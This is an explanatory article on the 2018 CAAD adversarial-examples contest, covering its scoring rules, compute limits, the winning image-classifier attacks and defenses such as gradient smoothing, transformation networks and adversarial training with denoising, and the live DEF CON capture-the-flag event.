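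The time limit fell from 5 seconds per image to 1, but the switch from the K80 to the much faster P100 offset much of the cut. Sharma and colleagues tested TSAIL's 2017 non-targeted attack under the new conditions. The attack improves each image in small steps, computing gradients for eight classifiers at every step. It took 10 steps in 2017 and had time for 7 under CAAD's limit.

In 2017 the attack needed 80 gradient computations per image (10 steps times 8 classifiers) and typically took 4.23 seconds, or about 19 computations per second. In 2018 it completed 56 in a second. By this estimate, the new machines were about three times as fast on this task, which made up for most of the cut in the time limit. Larger batches also helped a little, because the measured time included loading the classifiers, and a CAAD program could spread that loading time over 1,000 images instead of 100.

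Sharma's team entered the shortened attack in one of CAAD's development rounds, and it placed seventh. Because the code was public, any team could submit the previous year's winning program on the first day. It isn't clear whether CAAD also required teams to publish their code, but Sharma's team did.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Under CAAD's all-or-nothing rule, a defense that misread one attacker's version of a photograph lost the whole photograph. In the notation above, the score becomes

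score(d) = (1 / N) · Σₖ Πₐ [d labels attack a's version of photograph k correctly]

The only real change is that a product over the attacks replaces the sum. One zero makes the whole product zero.

Suppose a defense faces three attacks on each of four photographs. It labels the first photograph correctly every time, but only attack A fools it on the second, only attack B on the third, and only attack C on the fourth. It gives 9 correct labels out of 12, an average of 75%, and its accuracy against each attack is also 75%. Its all-or-nothing score is 25%, because it labels only the first photograph correctly under all three attacks.

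With many attackers the losses mount quickly. Suppose a defense is right 98% of the time against each of 48 attackers, and that their successes are independent. The chance that a photograph survives them all is

0.98⁴⁸ ≈ 0.379

so a defense that looks almost perfect against any one attacker keeps only about 38% of the photographs. To keep half of them, it would need to be right about 98.6% of the time against each.

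Real attackers aren't independent. The defense would withstand every attack on 98% of the photographs if all 48 attackers fooled it on the same 2%, but on only 4% if each fooled it on a different 2%. The true figure must lie between these, and is probably above the 38% expected from independent attackers, since many attackers start from the same public code and some photographs are harder than others for everyone.

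The score also depends on how many attackers enter. Assuming independence, the defense in this example would keep 90% of photographs against five attackers, 38% against 48 and about 5% against the 145 that counted in 2017. Another attacker can lower the score but never raise it, so a CAAD score can't be compared with one from a contest with a different set of attackers, even if every other rule is the same.

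A worse flaw of averaging is that weak attacks inflate the defenses' scores. In 2017 the organizers' simple baseline, the fast gradient sign method, came 44th among the non-targeted attacks, so about half the field did no better than a method from 2014. The defenses also earned points against 65 targeted attacks, which were much weaker on the whole. Someone who wants to break a real system will use the best attack available. All-or-nothing scoring comes closer to this situation but is harsher in one respect, because it lets the attackers pool their successes, as if one person owned all 48 programs and could pick the best for each photograph.

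In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie and colleagues tested TSAIL's 2017 defense under the new rule against that year's five best attacks, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and a budget of 32. The defense scored 0.04%, meaning it withstood all five attacks on about 20 photographs. Without the two most effective attacks, the score rose to 13.4%. According to the links in the paper, those two came from Preferred Networks and a contestant called toshi_k, who had finished fourth and fifth in 2017.

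The scoring accounts for only part of the fall from 95.3% to 0.04%, because the test also at least doubled the budget and used harder photographs. In the 2017 contest, TSAIL's winning defense scored 11.8% against the single attack that hurt it most. An all-or-nothing score can't be higher than the score against the worst single attack, so on the original photographs with the original budgets, the new rule alone would have cut TSAIL's score from 95.3% to 11.8% or less.

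Later robustness researchers have also favored strict tests. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen and several coauthors built a public benchmark for defenses that uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of different attacks. A defense gets credit for an image only if none of the attacks succeeds. Every defense faces the same set, so scores don't depend on the number of entrants.

Sharma and colleagues, who placed third in the defense track, described CAAD's format as identical to that of 2017 except for the perturbation budget and the computing limit. They didn't mention the change in scoring, although it was arguably the biggest change. They may have listed only what affected their attacks, which were the main subject of their paper, or the organizers may have announced the scoring late or explained it poorly. Xie and colleagues, who were on the winning side, reported the new scoring rule and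 had no obvious reason to get it wrong.

### How the organizers may have settled the rules

Nobody on CAAD's committee appears to have published an account of how they agreed on these rules. They may have had little to negotiate. Kurakin could have sent GeekPwn his old rules with three numbers changed, or GeekPwn's staff could have copied them from the 2017 website and asked for approval. The rules themselves and the organizers' other activities that year give some indirect evidence of what happened.

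The contest reused most of the NIPS 2017 contest's format, including the tracks, the kind of photographs, the submission of programs and the 24 gigabytes of memory. The people involved were also largely the same. Reusing the format was convenient because KEEN opened registration only 22 days after announcing the contest, although planning may have begun long before.

It is a little surprising that Kurakin would want the old format again, because he, Brendel and others wrote in the proposal for the Adversarial Vision Challenge that the 2017 contest had tested models against attacks "only indirectly", which made the defenders' job simpler. Their new contest let an attack query each defense and look for the smallest change that would fool it, so it needed no fixed limit on the size of the change. The rules on AIcrowd also required defenses to give the same answer every time, which would have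 excluded the 2017 runner-up, a defense that resized and padded images at random. A defense had 40 milliseconds per image on a K80 GPU, while TSAIL's winning defense in 2017 had needed about half a second.

In the spring of 2018, Kurakin was helping to run a contest designed to fix the weaknesses of the format that CAAD adopted. He may have seen CAAD as a useful second round of the old contest and the new contest as a separate experiment, or he may have had little to do with CAAD's details. Either could explain why CAAD reused the template, so the reuse is poor evidence of how much work the American directors did.

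The scoring rule gives more evidence of who was involved. Kurakin and colleagues had concluded from the poor worst-case scores in the 2017 contest that models with high average accuracy would still fail if an attacker could find the right examples. Anyone who took that finding seriously would want a stricter score the next time. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Zhu all coauthored the report, so any of them could have suggested the stricter score.

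The release of the 2017 code was another reason for all-or-nothing scoring. If 20 teams submit slightly different copies of one attack, an average counts that attack 20 times, and a defense tuned against it looks much better than it should. Under all-or-nothing scoring, exact copies make no difference. A hacker could have arrived at the same rule without reading any of this. At a contest like GeekPwn, one working break-in is enough to show that a device is insecure, and nobody averages it with the failed attempts. The rule fits how both sides think, which is perhaps why it was adopted, if they discussed it.

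The need for cheap evaluation probably explains the time limit. With the 48 attacks that Xie and colleagues mention, about 20 defenses and 1,000 photographs, the worst case is easy to work out. Assume that each program used its full second per image, that the limit applied to attacks and defenses alike, and that the organizers ran every defense on every attack's output, one program at a time:

- 48 × 1,000 = 48,000 seconds for the attacks
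- 20 × 48 × 1,000 = 960,000 seconds for the defenses

The total is 1,008,000 seconds, or 280 hours. One P100 would take just under 12 days, and ten a little over a day. With the 2017 time limit and 5,000 photographs, the same entries could have taken 292 days on a single K80.

The organizers had to set the limit before they knew how many teams would enter. A field as large as 2017's would have needed up to 4,875 machine-days under the old rules and 195 under the new ones. Google had supplied 100 machines for the first contest. If KEEN had to rent its own, it could have handled 195 machine-days with ten or twenty machines, but would have struggled with 4,875.

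Saving computing time doesn't explain the other changes. An attack takes as long to run with a budget of 32 as with one of 16. All-or-nothing scoring could in theory save time, because once a defense misclassifies one version of a photograph, it can't earn the point for that photograph and the organizers needn't test the other versions. But if CAAD kept the 2017 method for scoring attacks, which gave an attack points for each defense it fooled, the organizers had to run every combination anyway.

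The doubled budget is the hardest change to explain. GeekPwn was known for hacks performed on stage, and it may have wanted effects that an audience could see. A larger budget makes attacks succeed more often, which would have suited a live show. TechNode opened its article by asking readers whether they had ever watched such a contest in real time, and GeekPwn later praised the "visual demonstrations" at its event in Shanghai.

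There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. Those demonstrations were part of the live CAAD CTF, while the online contest ran programs on servers with no audience. Larger changes to an image also make an attack less impressive. The panda picture misclassified as a gibbon impressed people because it looked the same as the original, and GeekPwn's own publicity stressed changes too subtle for the human eye. An organizer who cared mainly about the audience might well have lowered the limit.

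The 2017 results suggest a more technical motive: the organizers may have doubled the budget to give targeted attacks a better chance. The targeted track had been disappointing, with every attack failing completely against at least one defense. TSAIL, which won the track, had found that its targeted examples didn't transfer at all, so it attacked the classifiers it expected defenders to use. If the aim was to help such attacks, the larger budget wasn't enough by itself. Sharma and colleagues tried the usual approach of taking gradient steps against several classifiers at once, but their targeted examples failed to transfer even with a budget of 32.

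## What the winning entries did and what their scores show

GeekPwn's November 2018 results gave rankings for all three tracks but no scores. Xie and colleagues, who won the defense track, later published the top defenses' scores. The only figures on the winning attacks come from tests that contestants ran themselves.

| Place | Non-targeted attack | Targeted attack | Defense | Defense score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
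| 1 | ysharma1126 | ysharma1126 | FAIR & JHU | 50.6% |
| 2 | Labmem2018 | TSAIL | TSAIL | 40.8% |
| 3 | TSAIL | NorthwestSec | ysharma1126 | Under 10% |
| 4 | NorthwestSec | Teaflow | dlight | Under 10% |
| 5 | Teaflow | RNG | Kunlin | Under 10% |

FAIR & JHU stands for Facebook AI Research and Johns Hopkins University. The winners' papers agree with this ranking, but the USTC paper on attack networks, *CAAD 2018*, puts its team's two networks second and third in the non-targeted track. The team had entered them as "Hooin Zira" and "DLight". GeekPwn lists neither name in that track. It lists a dlight in the defense track, but describes the members as researchers connected with the Chinese company SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The USTC paper's lead author, Xiaoyi Dong, has a university email address that begins with "dlight".

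GeekPwn's release names one member of dlight twice, with two different descriptions, so its writer may have confused two teams. Labmem2018 could be another name for Hooin Zira, in which case only third place is in dispute. *[读论文]CAAD-2018 Targeted Attack方向季军技术报告*, a Chinese blog post about NorthwestSec's technical report, puts that team fourth in the non-targeted track, which supports GeekPwn's list. That placing also fits the earlier guess that the organizers kept only each team's best entry, because NorthwestSec would have been fifth if both USTC entries had counted.

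### The winning non-targeted attack

CAAD's limit of one second per photograph was hard on attackers who worked in the usual way. TSAIL's winning program from 2017 repeated the fast gradient sign step several times and added momentum, a running record of past gradients. Dong (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, gives the update for that record, and the image then moves by its sign:

g_new = μ · g_old + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

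x_new = clip(x_old + α · sign(g_new))

Here ‖∇J‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and dividing by it puts every step on the same scale. The number α is the step size, and μ sets how much earlier gradients count. With μ = 1, g is a running total of the scaled gradients. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is +5, then −1, then +4. Without momentum, the program would raise the value, lower it and raise it again. The running totals are 5, 4 and 8, so with momentum it raises the value all three times.

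Sharma and colleagues explain why momentum helps. One large step makes a weak attack because the gradient may no longer be accurate by the end of the step. Many small steps reliably fool the stand-in classifiers, but they exploit peculiarities that other classifiers don't share. Momentum steadies the direction of the steps and helps the attack transfer to other classifiers. The method still needs a fresh gradient from every stand-in at every step, and CAAD allowed little time for this.

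Sharma's team avoided the problem with an adversarial transformation network, a neural network that alters photographs. Training adjusts the network's weights until the altered photographs fool a set of classifiers. This can take a long time, but it happens before the contest. The trained network then alters each new photograph in a single pass without computing gradients, which makes it faster than even the one-step method from 2014.

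The network could change each pixel value by up to 16, and CAAD allowed 32, so the team doubled every change. If the network raised a value from 120 to 131, the program made it 142. This crude step suits a non-targeted attack. In a targeted attack, doubling the change could overshoot and make the classifier give a label other than the chosen one.

The team compared its attack with a version of TSAIL's 2017 method that the team had cut to seven steps to meet the time limit. The table shows the share of the 1,000 practice photographs on which each attack succeeded.

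| Classifier or defense | TSAIL's 2017 method | Network with doubled changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (ordinary training) | 100% | 100% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 (adversarial training) | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| NASNet (ordinary training) | 92.9% | 100% |
| TSAIL's 2017 defense | 69.9% | 100% |
| 2017 runner-up defense | 71.5% | 99.9% |
| Sharma's two-bit defense | 60.4% | 98.0% |
| Sharma's dropout defense | 60.8% | 66.7% |

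NASNet is the clearest test of transferability here, because neither attack used it as a stand-in. The two 2017 defenses contain classifiers that both attacks had targeted, so they were only partly new targets. The dropout defense, which blanks out random pixels and fills them in from their surroundings, did best against the network. But it misclassified 22.2% of unaltered photographs, and the team thought few contestants would submit a defense that lowered ordinary accuracy so much.

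Sharma's team probably didn't train the network itself. On its code page, ysharma1126, the team mentions only "a trained adversarial transformation network". In their paper, Sharma and colleagues wrote that they couldn't use this approach for targeted attacks because no trained network was available and they lacked the resources to train one. They also noticed that their altered pictures made classifiers output "jigsaw puzzle" whatever the photograph showed, and they described the same effect in the network that Preferred Networks had entered in 2017.

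That network had come fourth, as Akiba recounts in *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition*. The company's code page, *nips17 adversarial attack* by iwiwi, links to a download of it. If Sharma's team used that copy, the winning attack of 2018 was the fourth-placed attack of 2017 with its changes doubled. This would have been a legitimate and clever use of published code, but it would also mean that first place reflected the new budget and time limit more than any advance in attack methods.

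The USTC researchers trained their own networks with a simple loss, the probability of the classifier's original first choice minus that of its second choice. Lowering this loss pushes the second choice into first place. During training, they also added random noise to each altered picture before passing it to the stand-in classifier, so the networks had to find changes that still worked after small disturbances.

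In their single-classifier experiment, with a budget of 16, a network trained against Inception-v3 alone changed an average of 90% of the labels given by seven other classifiers, compared with 31% for TSAIL's 2017 method. Two of the seven had undergone adversarial training. The added noise raised the network's success rate from 58% to 83% against one of them and from 47% to 80% against the other.

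When the researchers enlarged each picture, shrank it and returned it to its original size, the USTC attack's success rate against Inception-ResNet-v2 fell from 93% to 34%. The rate for TSAIL's method fell much less, from 38% to 25%. A defender could therefore have weakened the USTC attack considerably by resizing pictures, at least at that budget.

At least two of the leading non-targeted entries did their heavy computing beforehand. CAAD's time limit applied only to the organizers' machines, which favored teams that could train a network in advance or download an existing one.

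### Targeted attacks that transfer

Targeted attacks couldn't use the same shortcut. Sharma and colleagues started from TSAIL's 2017 method and first tested whether it needed more time. A hundred times more computing barely helped against NASNet. After 1,000 steps, the attack made Inception-v3 give the chosen label on every photograph, but it succeeded on only 0.52% with NASNet. Picking one of the 1,000 labels at random would succeed about 0.1% of the time.

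They then tried slightly resizing the picture and padding its edges at random before computing each gradient. A change that works at many sizes and positions is less likely to depend on the details of one classifier. Cihang Xie and others had introduced this kind of attack in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018). It succeeded 73.0% of the time on average against leading defenses and baselines from the NIPS 2017 contest, 6.6 percentage points better than the 2017 winner. Xie had previously used random resizing in a defense that finished second in 2017, and he later helped win CAAD's defense track.

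With random resizing, the success rate against NASNet was 0.86% after 10 steps, about as many as CAAD's time limit allowed. It rose to 42.5% after 100 steps and 71.5% after 1,000.

The solution was to smooth the gradient. Before each step, the program replaced every gradient value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors. Suppose three neighboring values are +3, −1 and +2, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. The middle one becomes

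¼ · 3 + ½ · (−1) + ¼ · 2 = 0.75

so its sign changes from minus to plus, and the pixel now moves in the same direction as its neighbors. The finished perturbation consists of broad patches instead of isolated specks.

The next table gives success rates after 10 steps. Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2 were among the stand-ins.

| Method | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | NASNet | TSAIL's 2017 defense | 2017 runner-up |
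|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL's 2017 method | 99.7% | 87.4% | 0.12% | 0% | 0.05% |
| With random resizing | 73.5% | 17.9% | 0.86% | 0.05% | 17.6% |
| With smoothing | 99.8% | 82.4% | 29.6% | 62.9% | 45.3% |
| With both | 98.1% | 72.7% | 45.9% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Smoothing raised success against NASNet from chance level to nearly 30% without adding steps. Adding random resizing raised it to 45.9% but somewhat reduced success against the stand-ins. The final entry differed slightly from the version in the table. The team dropped Inception-v3 as a stand-in, expecting few defenders to use it, and attacked the five publicly released adversarially trained classifiers. It also applied random resizing in only about half the steps. The paper doesn't report success rates for this final version.

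Sharma and colleagues admitted that they didn't really understand why smoothing worked so well. NorthwestSec, which also smoothed its gradients, suggested in its technical report that adversarial training tends to leave a classifier with jagged gradients, where an attack can get stuck, and that averaging evens them out.

*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation Invariant Attacks* (Dong, 2019) gives a more precise account of why smoothing helps. An attacker who wants a change that still works if the picture moves a few pixels in any direction could make many shifted copies, compute a gradient for each and average them. But a classifier reacts in nearly the same way to a slightly shifted picture, so each copy's gradient is roughly the original gradient, shifted. Averaging shifted copies of one gradient is the same as blurring it, so a blur over a 7-by-7 square approximates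 49 gradient computations with only one. That would explain why smoothing helped within 10 steps while random resizing, which tries one variation at a time, needed hundreds.

Smoothing wasn't new in 2018. *kaggle nips 2017 adversarial attack* describes how the contestant toshi-k used it to place fifth in the non-targeted track of the NIPS 2017 contest and ninth in the targeted track. In the targeted track, toshi-k found that smoothing sometimes made the attack worse, so applied it cautiously. Sharma's team may have had more success because a budget of 32 leaves room for broad, smooth changes. NorthwestSec openly built on toshi-k's code, so the first- and third-place entries in the targeted track both used a technique already available in the previous year's published code.

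### The two-bit defense

Sharma's team took third place in the defense track with a modified version of its two-bit defense. The paper's claim that the defense removes a perturbation of 32 is too strong, because a change of that size can still push many pixel values into another band. The defense can even enlarge the change. If an attacker raises a value from 60 to 92, the classifier receives 64 instead of 0, which is twice the original change. Raising a value from 63 to 64, the smallest possible change, also makes the classifier receive 64 instead of 0.

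The team's own tests also contradict the claim. The defense was right on 89.3% of unaltered photographs, and it would do as well on altered ones if two bits removed the perturbation. Its accuracy was 73.3% against the fast gradient sign method, 39.6% against TSAIL's 2017 method and 2.0% against the attack that Sharma's team was about to enter.

To repair the defense, the researchers first added mild random noise before the cut to two bits, which raised accuracy against their own attack to 23.8%. They then made the defense return its second choice whenever its first was "jigsaw puzzle", which raised accuracy to 42.0%. They acknowledged that this second change worked only because they knew exactly what the attack would do. It did little harm, except that the defense would now misclassify a photograph of a real jigsaw puzzle. It would be useless against a different attack, and accuracy against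 TSAIL's method was 44.2% with or without it.

### How the winning defense worked

Xie and colleagues at Facebook and Johns Hopkins relied mainly on adversarial training, which Facebook had enough computers to run. Sharma's team had considered this the only defense that had held up so far, but thought it required too much computing to be practical on ImageNet.

The Facebook and Johns Hopkins team attacked the current network on every batch of training photographs, using projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes many small gradient steps, and if a pixel value changes by more than a set limit, it moves the value back to that limit. The team used 30 steps of size 1 with a limit of 16, and aimed each attack at a wrong label chosen at random. In 80% of the batches, the attack started from a random point within the limit instead of the original picture. The team then trained the network only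 on the altered photographs.

Running 30 attack steps before each training step took about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. Training ResNet-152, a large network, took about 52 hours on 128 Nvidia V100 graphics processors. That is 6,656 processor-hours, or about nine months on one processor.

The team also added new parts to the network. Each layer of an image classifier produces feature maps, grids of numbers that show where the layer has found certain patterns. For an unaltered photograph, the strong values mostly lie on the object. Xie and colleagues found that adversarial examples also produced strong values in irrelevant areas, even when the picture looked normal. In one case, the network mistook a digital clock for a space heater, and the feature map was noisy across the whole image. This noise grows as the picture passes through the layers.

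Their denoising block replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

y_i = (1 / C) · Σⱼ f(x_i, x_j) · x_j

Here x_i is the features at position i, and f is large when two positions have similar features. C scales the weights so they add up to 1. Averaging strengthens patterns that appear in several places and shrinks isolated noise. It can also erase useful detail, so the block adjusts the result with a small learned layer and adds it back to the original features. Without that last step, the network failed to train.

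To measure what each part contributed, the team ran several versions of ResNet-152 through the same all-or-nothing test, which used five attacks from 2017. TSAIL's old defense had scored 0.04% on that test.

| Network, all with adversarial training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 43.1% |
| With four added blocks that do no denoising | 44.1% |
| With four denoising blocks | 46.4% |
| With denoising after every block of the network | 49.5% |

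Most of the robustness came from adversarial training. The denoising blocks together added 6.4 percentage points, though part of that gain may have come from the extra layers. With four blocks, where the table allows a fair comparison, the extra layers added 1.0 point and the denoising added 2.3.

The four denoising blocks may have made the classifier more accurate in general without making it much harder to attack. They raised its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 62.3% to 65.3%, but the five attacks still lowered its accuracy by 18.9 points, compared with 19.2 points without the blocks. The same blocks made no real difference in networks with ordinary training, though, so they seem to help with something specific to adversarial training.

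Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by more than 16 points, from the 78.9% that ResNet-152 reaches with ordinary training. Most of the photographs that the four-block version got wrong in the all-or-nothing test were probably ones it would have mislabeled without any attack.

For the contest, the team used a different network, ResNeXt-101, with denoising throughout. It scored 50.6% against 48 attackers, 9.8 points ahead of TSAIL. If the test set had 1,000 photographs, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Many of the other defenses scored below 1%.

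### Attacks on the winning model

CAAD's attackers had never seen the winning defense, but Xie and colleagues also tested it against white-box attacks that could use gradients from the whole network, including the denoising blocks. With a maximum perturbation of 16, half of CAAD's limit, the defense was 56.0% accurate after 10 attack steps and 40.4% after 100. The ResNet-152 version with four denoising blocks was 45.5% accurate after 100 steps and 42.6% after 2,000, so the additional steps had little effect.

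The best earlier result on a comparable 10-step test was 27.9%, for a method by Harini Kannan and two of CAAD's directors, Kurakin and Goodfellow. Other researchers had already disputed that method's robustness. Xie's figures also need some caution, because all these white-box attacks were targeted, with randomly chosen target labels. Non-targeted attacks are easier and might well have succeeded more often.

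The team released its trained networks, which let others attack them directly. *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested a method that keeps running averages of past gradients, adjusts the step size for each pixel, and produces a series of adversarial examples instead of one. The researchers again used targeted attacks with a budget of 16 and measured how often the attacks succeeded.

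| Attack on the winning ResNeXt-101 | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| PGD with momentum | 3.4% | 23.8% |
| The new method | 17.5% | 36.4% |

The new method was more than three times as successful as PGD after 10 steps, but its lead shrank to about five percentage points after 100. The winning model had weaknesses that its developers' tests had missed, but it did not fail completely. Adding momentum, the technique used by the winner of both attack tracks in 2017, made PGD less effective here. The denoising blocks still gave some protection. After 100 steps, the new method succeeded on 35.1% of photographs with plain ResNet-152 and 31.5% with the denoising version.

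TSAIL's 2017 defense and the runner-up both did very well in their own contest but failed once attackers could study them. The winner under CAAD's stricter scoring held up better, although one case can't prove that the scoring was the reason.

### What a contest score measures

A score of 50.6% means that, for about half the photographs, none of 48 attack programs fooled the defense. Other changes within the same perturbation budget might still fool it on some of those photographs, so the score is an upper limit on the defense's robustness for this set of photographs and this budget.

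Some of the Facebook and Johns Hopkins defense's success may also have come from being unfamiliar to the attackers. Sharma's team chose its stand-ins by guessing which classifiers defenders would use, and settled on five publicly released networks. The Facebook and Johns Hopkins network was new, so no attacker could have used it as a stand-in. In a second contest under the same rules, every attacker could have used the released model, and its score would probably have been lower.

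The score also covers only one kind of change, at one size. A defense that does well within the limit might fail completely when someone rotates the picture or covers part of it with a sticker. In his 2020 benchmark, Dong searched for the smallest change that let each attack succeed, so he could plot accuracy against the size of the change. Such a curve can show that one defense is better against small changes and another against large ones, which a contest score at a single fixed limit cannot show.

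Researchers now usually compare defenses on a standing benchmark. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, maintains a public ranking based on the AutoAttack set of attacks, which can use the model itself. It also includes results from attacks designed for a particular defense. This test is harder than CAAD's in one sense, because a model is no longer protected by being unfamiliar to the attacker. But the standard attacks are public, so a defender can tune a model against them before submitting it. CAAD's contestants couldn't do this because their rivals' entries were secret.

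Adversarial training takes less computing than it did in 2018, but it still greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered photographs. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with a budget of only 4. The network labeled 75.3% of unaltered photographs correctly after ordinary training, but at most 0.14% under attack. Standard adversarial training took about six days of computing and gave 64.0% on unaltered photographs and 35% to 37% under attack. Their faster method took about two days and gave almost the same accuracy under attack, but only 59.2% on unaltered photographs.

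In 2025, researchers were still improving on the approach behind CAAD's winning non-targeted entry. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) train a network to produce perturbations that disturb neurons inside a stand-in classifier, aiming to make the perturbations transfer better to other models. They ran their experiments on an Nvidia GeForce RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card.

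## Live contests and the systems they attacked

GeekPwn also held two live CAAD contests in 2018, in Las Vegas in August and in Shanghai in October. In Las Vegas, six teams attacked one another's image classifiers. In Shanghai, the winners made a commercial Amazon service misidentify a Chinese television host as Arnold Schwarzenegger. The Las Vegas teams had accepted the risk of attack by taking part, but it is unknown whether Amazon agreed to the attack on its service or knew about it.

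### Who agrees to the attack

Consent to an attack is easiest to get when the organizers build the target themselves. They know what is in it, they can reset it after each attempt, and an attack harms nobody outside the contest. GeekPwn did this for robots at the Las Vegas event. LG_Cat's notice describes a room where miniature robots had to evade laser detectors and cameras, plant a listening device and open a safe. An organizer can do the same in machine learning by training a classifier and publishing it as the target.

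Contestants can also attack each other's systems, and by entering, each team agrees to be attacked under the contest's rules. In a student security contest run by MITRE, an American nonprofit, contestants may attack only the student-designed systems that the rules designate as targets, and only during the attack phase. Each team gives its source code to the teams that will attack it, which discourages designs that depend on secrecy. CAAD's online contest used entrants' own programs as targets too, but the attackers never saw the defenses they were attacking.

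Live contests can target commercial products whose makers and customers haven't agreed to take part. Some companies invite outsiders to look for flaws, but otherwise the organizers and contestants decide whether to attack a product. GeekPwn had worked this way for years, and in 2017 it invited attacks on AI services as well as devices. Yicai Global's *Female hacker cracks facial recognition system bicycle sharing apps in minutes* (2017) describes a typical performance, in which a contestant called tyy got past a face-recognition door system with an arbitrary face in two and a half minutes and cracked four bicycle-sharing apps in less than another minute.

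### The Las Vegas CTF

The first CAAD CTF took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference held in Las Vegas every summer. In many capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, teams defend their own servers while breaking into everyone else's. GeekPwn applied this format to image classifiers.

Each of the six invited teams brought one classifier. According to LG_Cat's notice, the contest had six rounds. In each round, every team received an unseen picture and altered it so that a rival's classifier would label it as the object the judges had named. A random draw on the spot paired the teams. Alibaba Cloud (2018), in an article about the Tsinghua team's win, adds that attackers got no information about a rival's model, not even sample outputs, so they had to rely on transferability.

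The classifiers also had to pass an accuracy test at the start. Otherwise, a team could have entered a program that named an object at random, which would almost never have produced the label the judges chose.

NorthwestSec, the runner-up, explained its defense in a GeekPwn talk soon after the contest, *How to leverage the open-source information*. The defense ran each picture through two classifiers, adapted from the winner and runner-up of the NIPS 2017 defense track. If they disagreed, it assumed an attack and returned a zero or a random number. If they agreed, it checked the label with a cruder method, which sorted pictures into ten broad groups without a neural network. If the label didn't fit the group, the defense again returned a meaningless answer. In the team's test of the cruder method, 94% of 1,000 photographs stayed in the same group after an attack had altered them.

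Such a defense would have limited use in a product because it can't identify the pictures it rejects, but in a contest of targeted attacks it only has to avoid one label out of a thousand. Brendel, Kurakin and their colleagues closed this loophole in the Adversarial Vision Challenge. Under the rules on AIcrowd, if a model failed to classify a legitimate picture, the organizers counted that as a success for the attacker.

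In NorthwestSec's own tests, six strong attacks almost never succeeded against its defense, but the defense still lost points in the contest. The team also misjudged its attacks. Because the rules set a speed limit for defenses but didn't cap the number of attacks, it chose its strongest methods without considering how long they took. This left time for only one or two attempts per round. LG_Cat's schedule allotted about three hours to the whole contest, or at most half an hour per round.

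TSAIL attacked several public networks at once and used momentum, as it had in 2017. Alibaba Cloud also describes two defenses from the group, without specifying whether TSAIL used them in Las Vegas. One tries to detect adversarial examples from the labels that a classifier *doesn't* choose. It removes the top label, rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1, and measures how evenly they are spread:

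H = −Σᵢ qᵢ · ln qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the rescaled probability of each remaining label. Suppose a classifier with four labels gives "cat" 70% and the other three 10% each. The remainder is even, and H is about 1.10. If it gives "cat" 70%, "dog" 28% and the last two 1% each, H is only 0.29. The second pattern is suspicious because an attacker who alters a picture of a dog just enough to have it labelled "cat" will tend to leave "dog" as a strong second choice. TSAIL trained its networks to spread the remainder evenly for genuine pictures, so that uneven ones would stand out. An attacker can still succeed, but has to move the picture into a much smaller region where the classifier both gives the label the attacker wants and spreads the remainder evenly.

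KEEN published the final order:

| Place | Team | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | Tsinghua University |
| 2 | NorthwestSec | Independent security researchers and data engineers |
| 3 | YYZZ | Yale graduates |
| Unplaced | UCNESL | Probably UCLA and Cornell |
| Unplaced | Blade | Tencent |
| Unplaced | JD-Omega | JD.com |

The ranking is weak evidence of which team had the best methods, because each team received only six pictures. A team that fools its opponent half the time has about an 11% chance of succeeding at least five times out of six, and among six such teams there is an even chance that at least one will. The draw added more luck. If each round's opponent was drawn afresh from five rivals, a team had a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of never meeting the weakest defense. The online contest had faults, but it used far more photographs and ran the entries against the whole field.

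The event probably took place on August 10, the date given by TechNode and LG_Cat's notice, rather than on August 11, the date given by KEEN. The accompanying talks ran on both dates. When Hou and Zhou presented their Tencent team's methods there in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, the person introducing the talk said the CTF had been "yesterday", which also points to August 10.

### CAAD Village

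GeekPwn held CAAD Village at the Flamingo hotel as one of DEF CON's "villages", which are side events on particular subjects. KEEN counted ten talks, and each of the six CTF teams appears to have given one.

Tianyu Pang presented TSAIL's work on momentum. Hou and Zhou described an attack that pushes a classifier's feature maps as far as possible from those of the original picture, instead of concentrating on the final label. It also penalizes jagged changes. They reasoned that because other networks have different architectures and parameters, a large distance between the feature maps helps the attack transfer. For their defense, they trained a network to keep the feature maps of altered and unaltered pictures close together.

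In *High Frequenzy Targeted Attacks*, Yao Zhao and Yuzhe Zhao were more skeptical about transfer. They argued that only a strong attack by someone who knows the classifier gets past existing defenses, and they offered a form of adversarial training against such attackers. Yao Zhao worked at Microsoft, Yuzhe Zhao worked at Google, and both had doctorates from Yale, so they were almost certainly the team YYZZ, whose name also fits their initials. *Explanation*, by Guo and Cuevas, covered their own team's methods. That team was probably JD-Omega, since Wenbo Guo was a Penn State student interning at JD.com.

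Moustafa Alzantot and Yash Sharma, who wrote *Practical adversarial attacks against challenging models environments*, probably competed as UCNESL. Alzantot was at UCLA, which has a laboratory called NESL, and Sharma was a visiting scientist at Cornell. If so, two of the three people who went on to win CAAD's online contest finished outside the top three in Las Vegas. They may have improved their attacks in the meantime, but six pictures were too few to rank the teams reliably.

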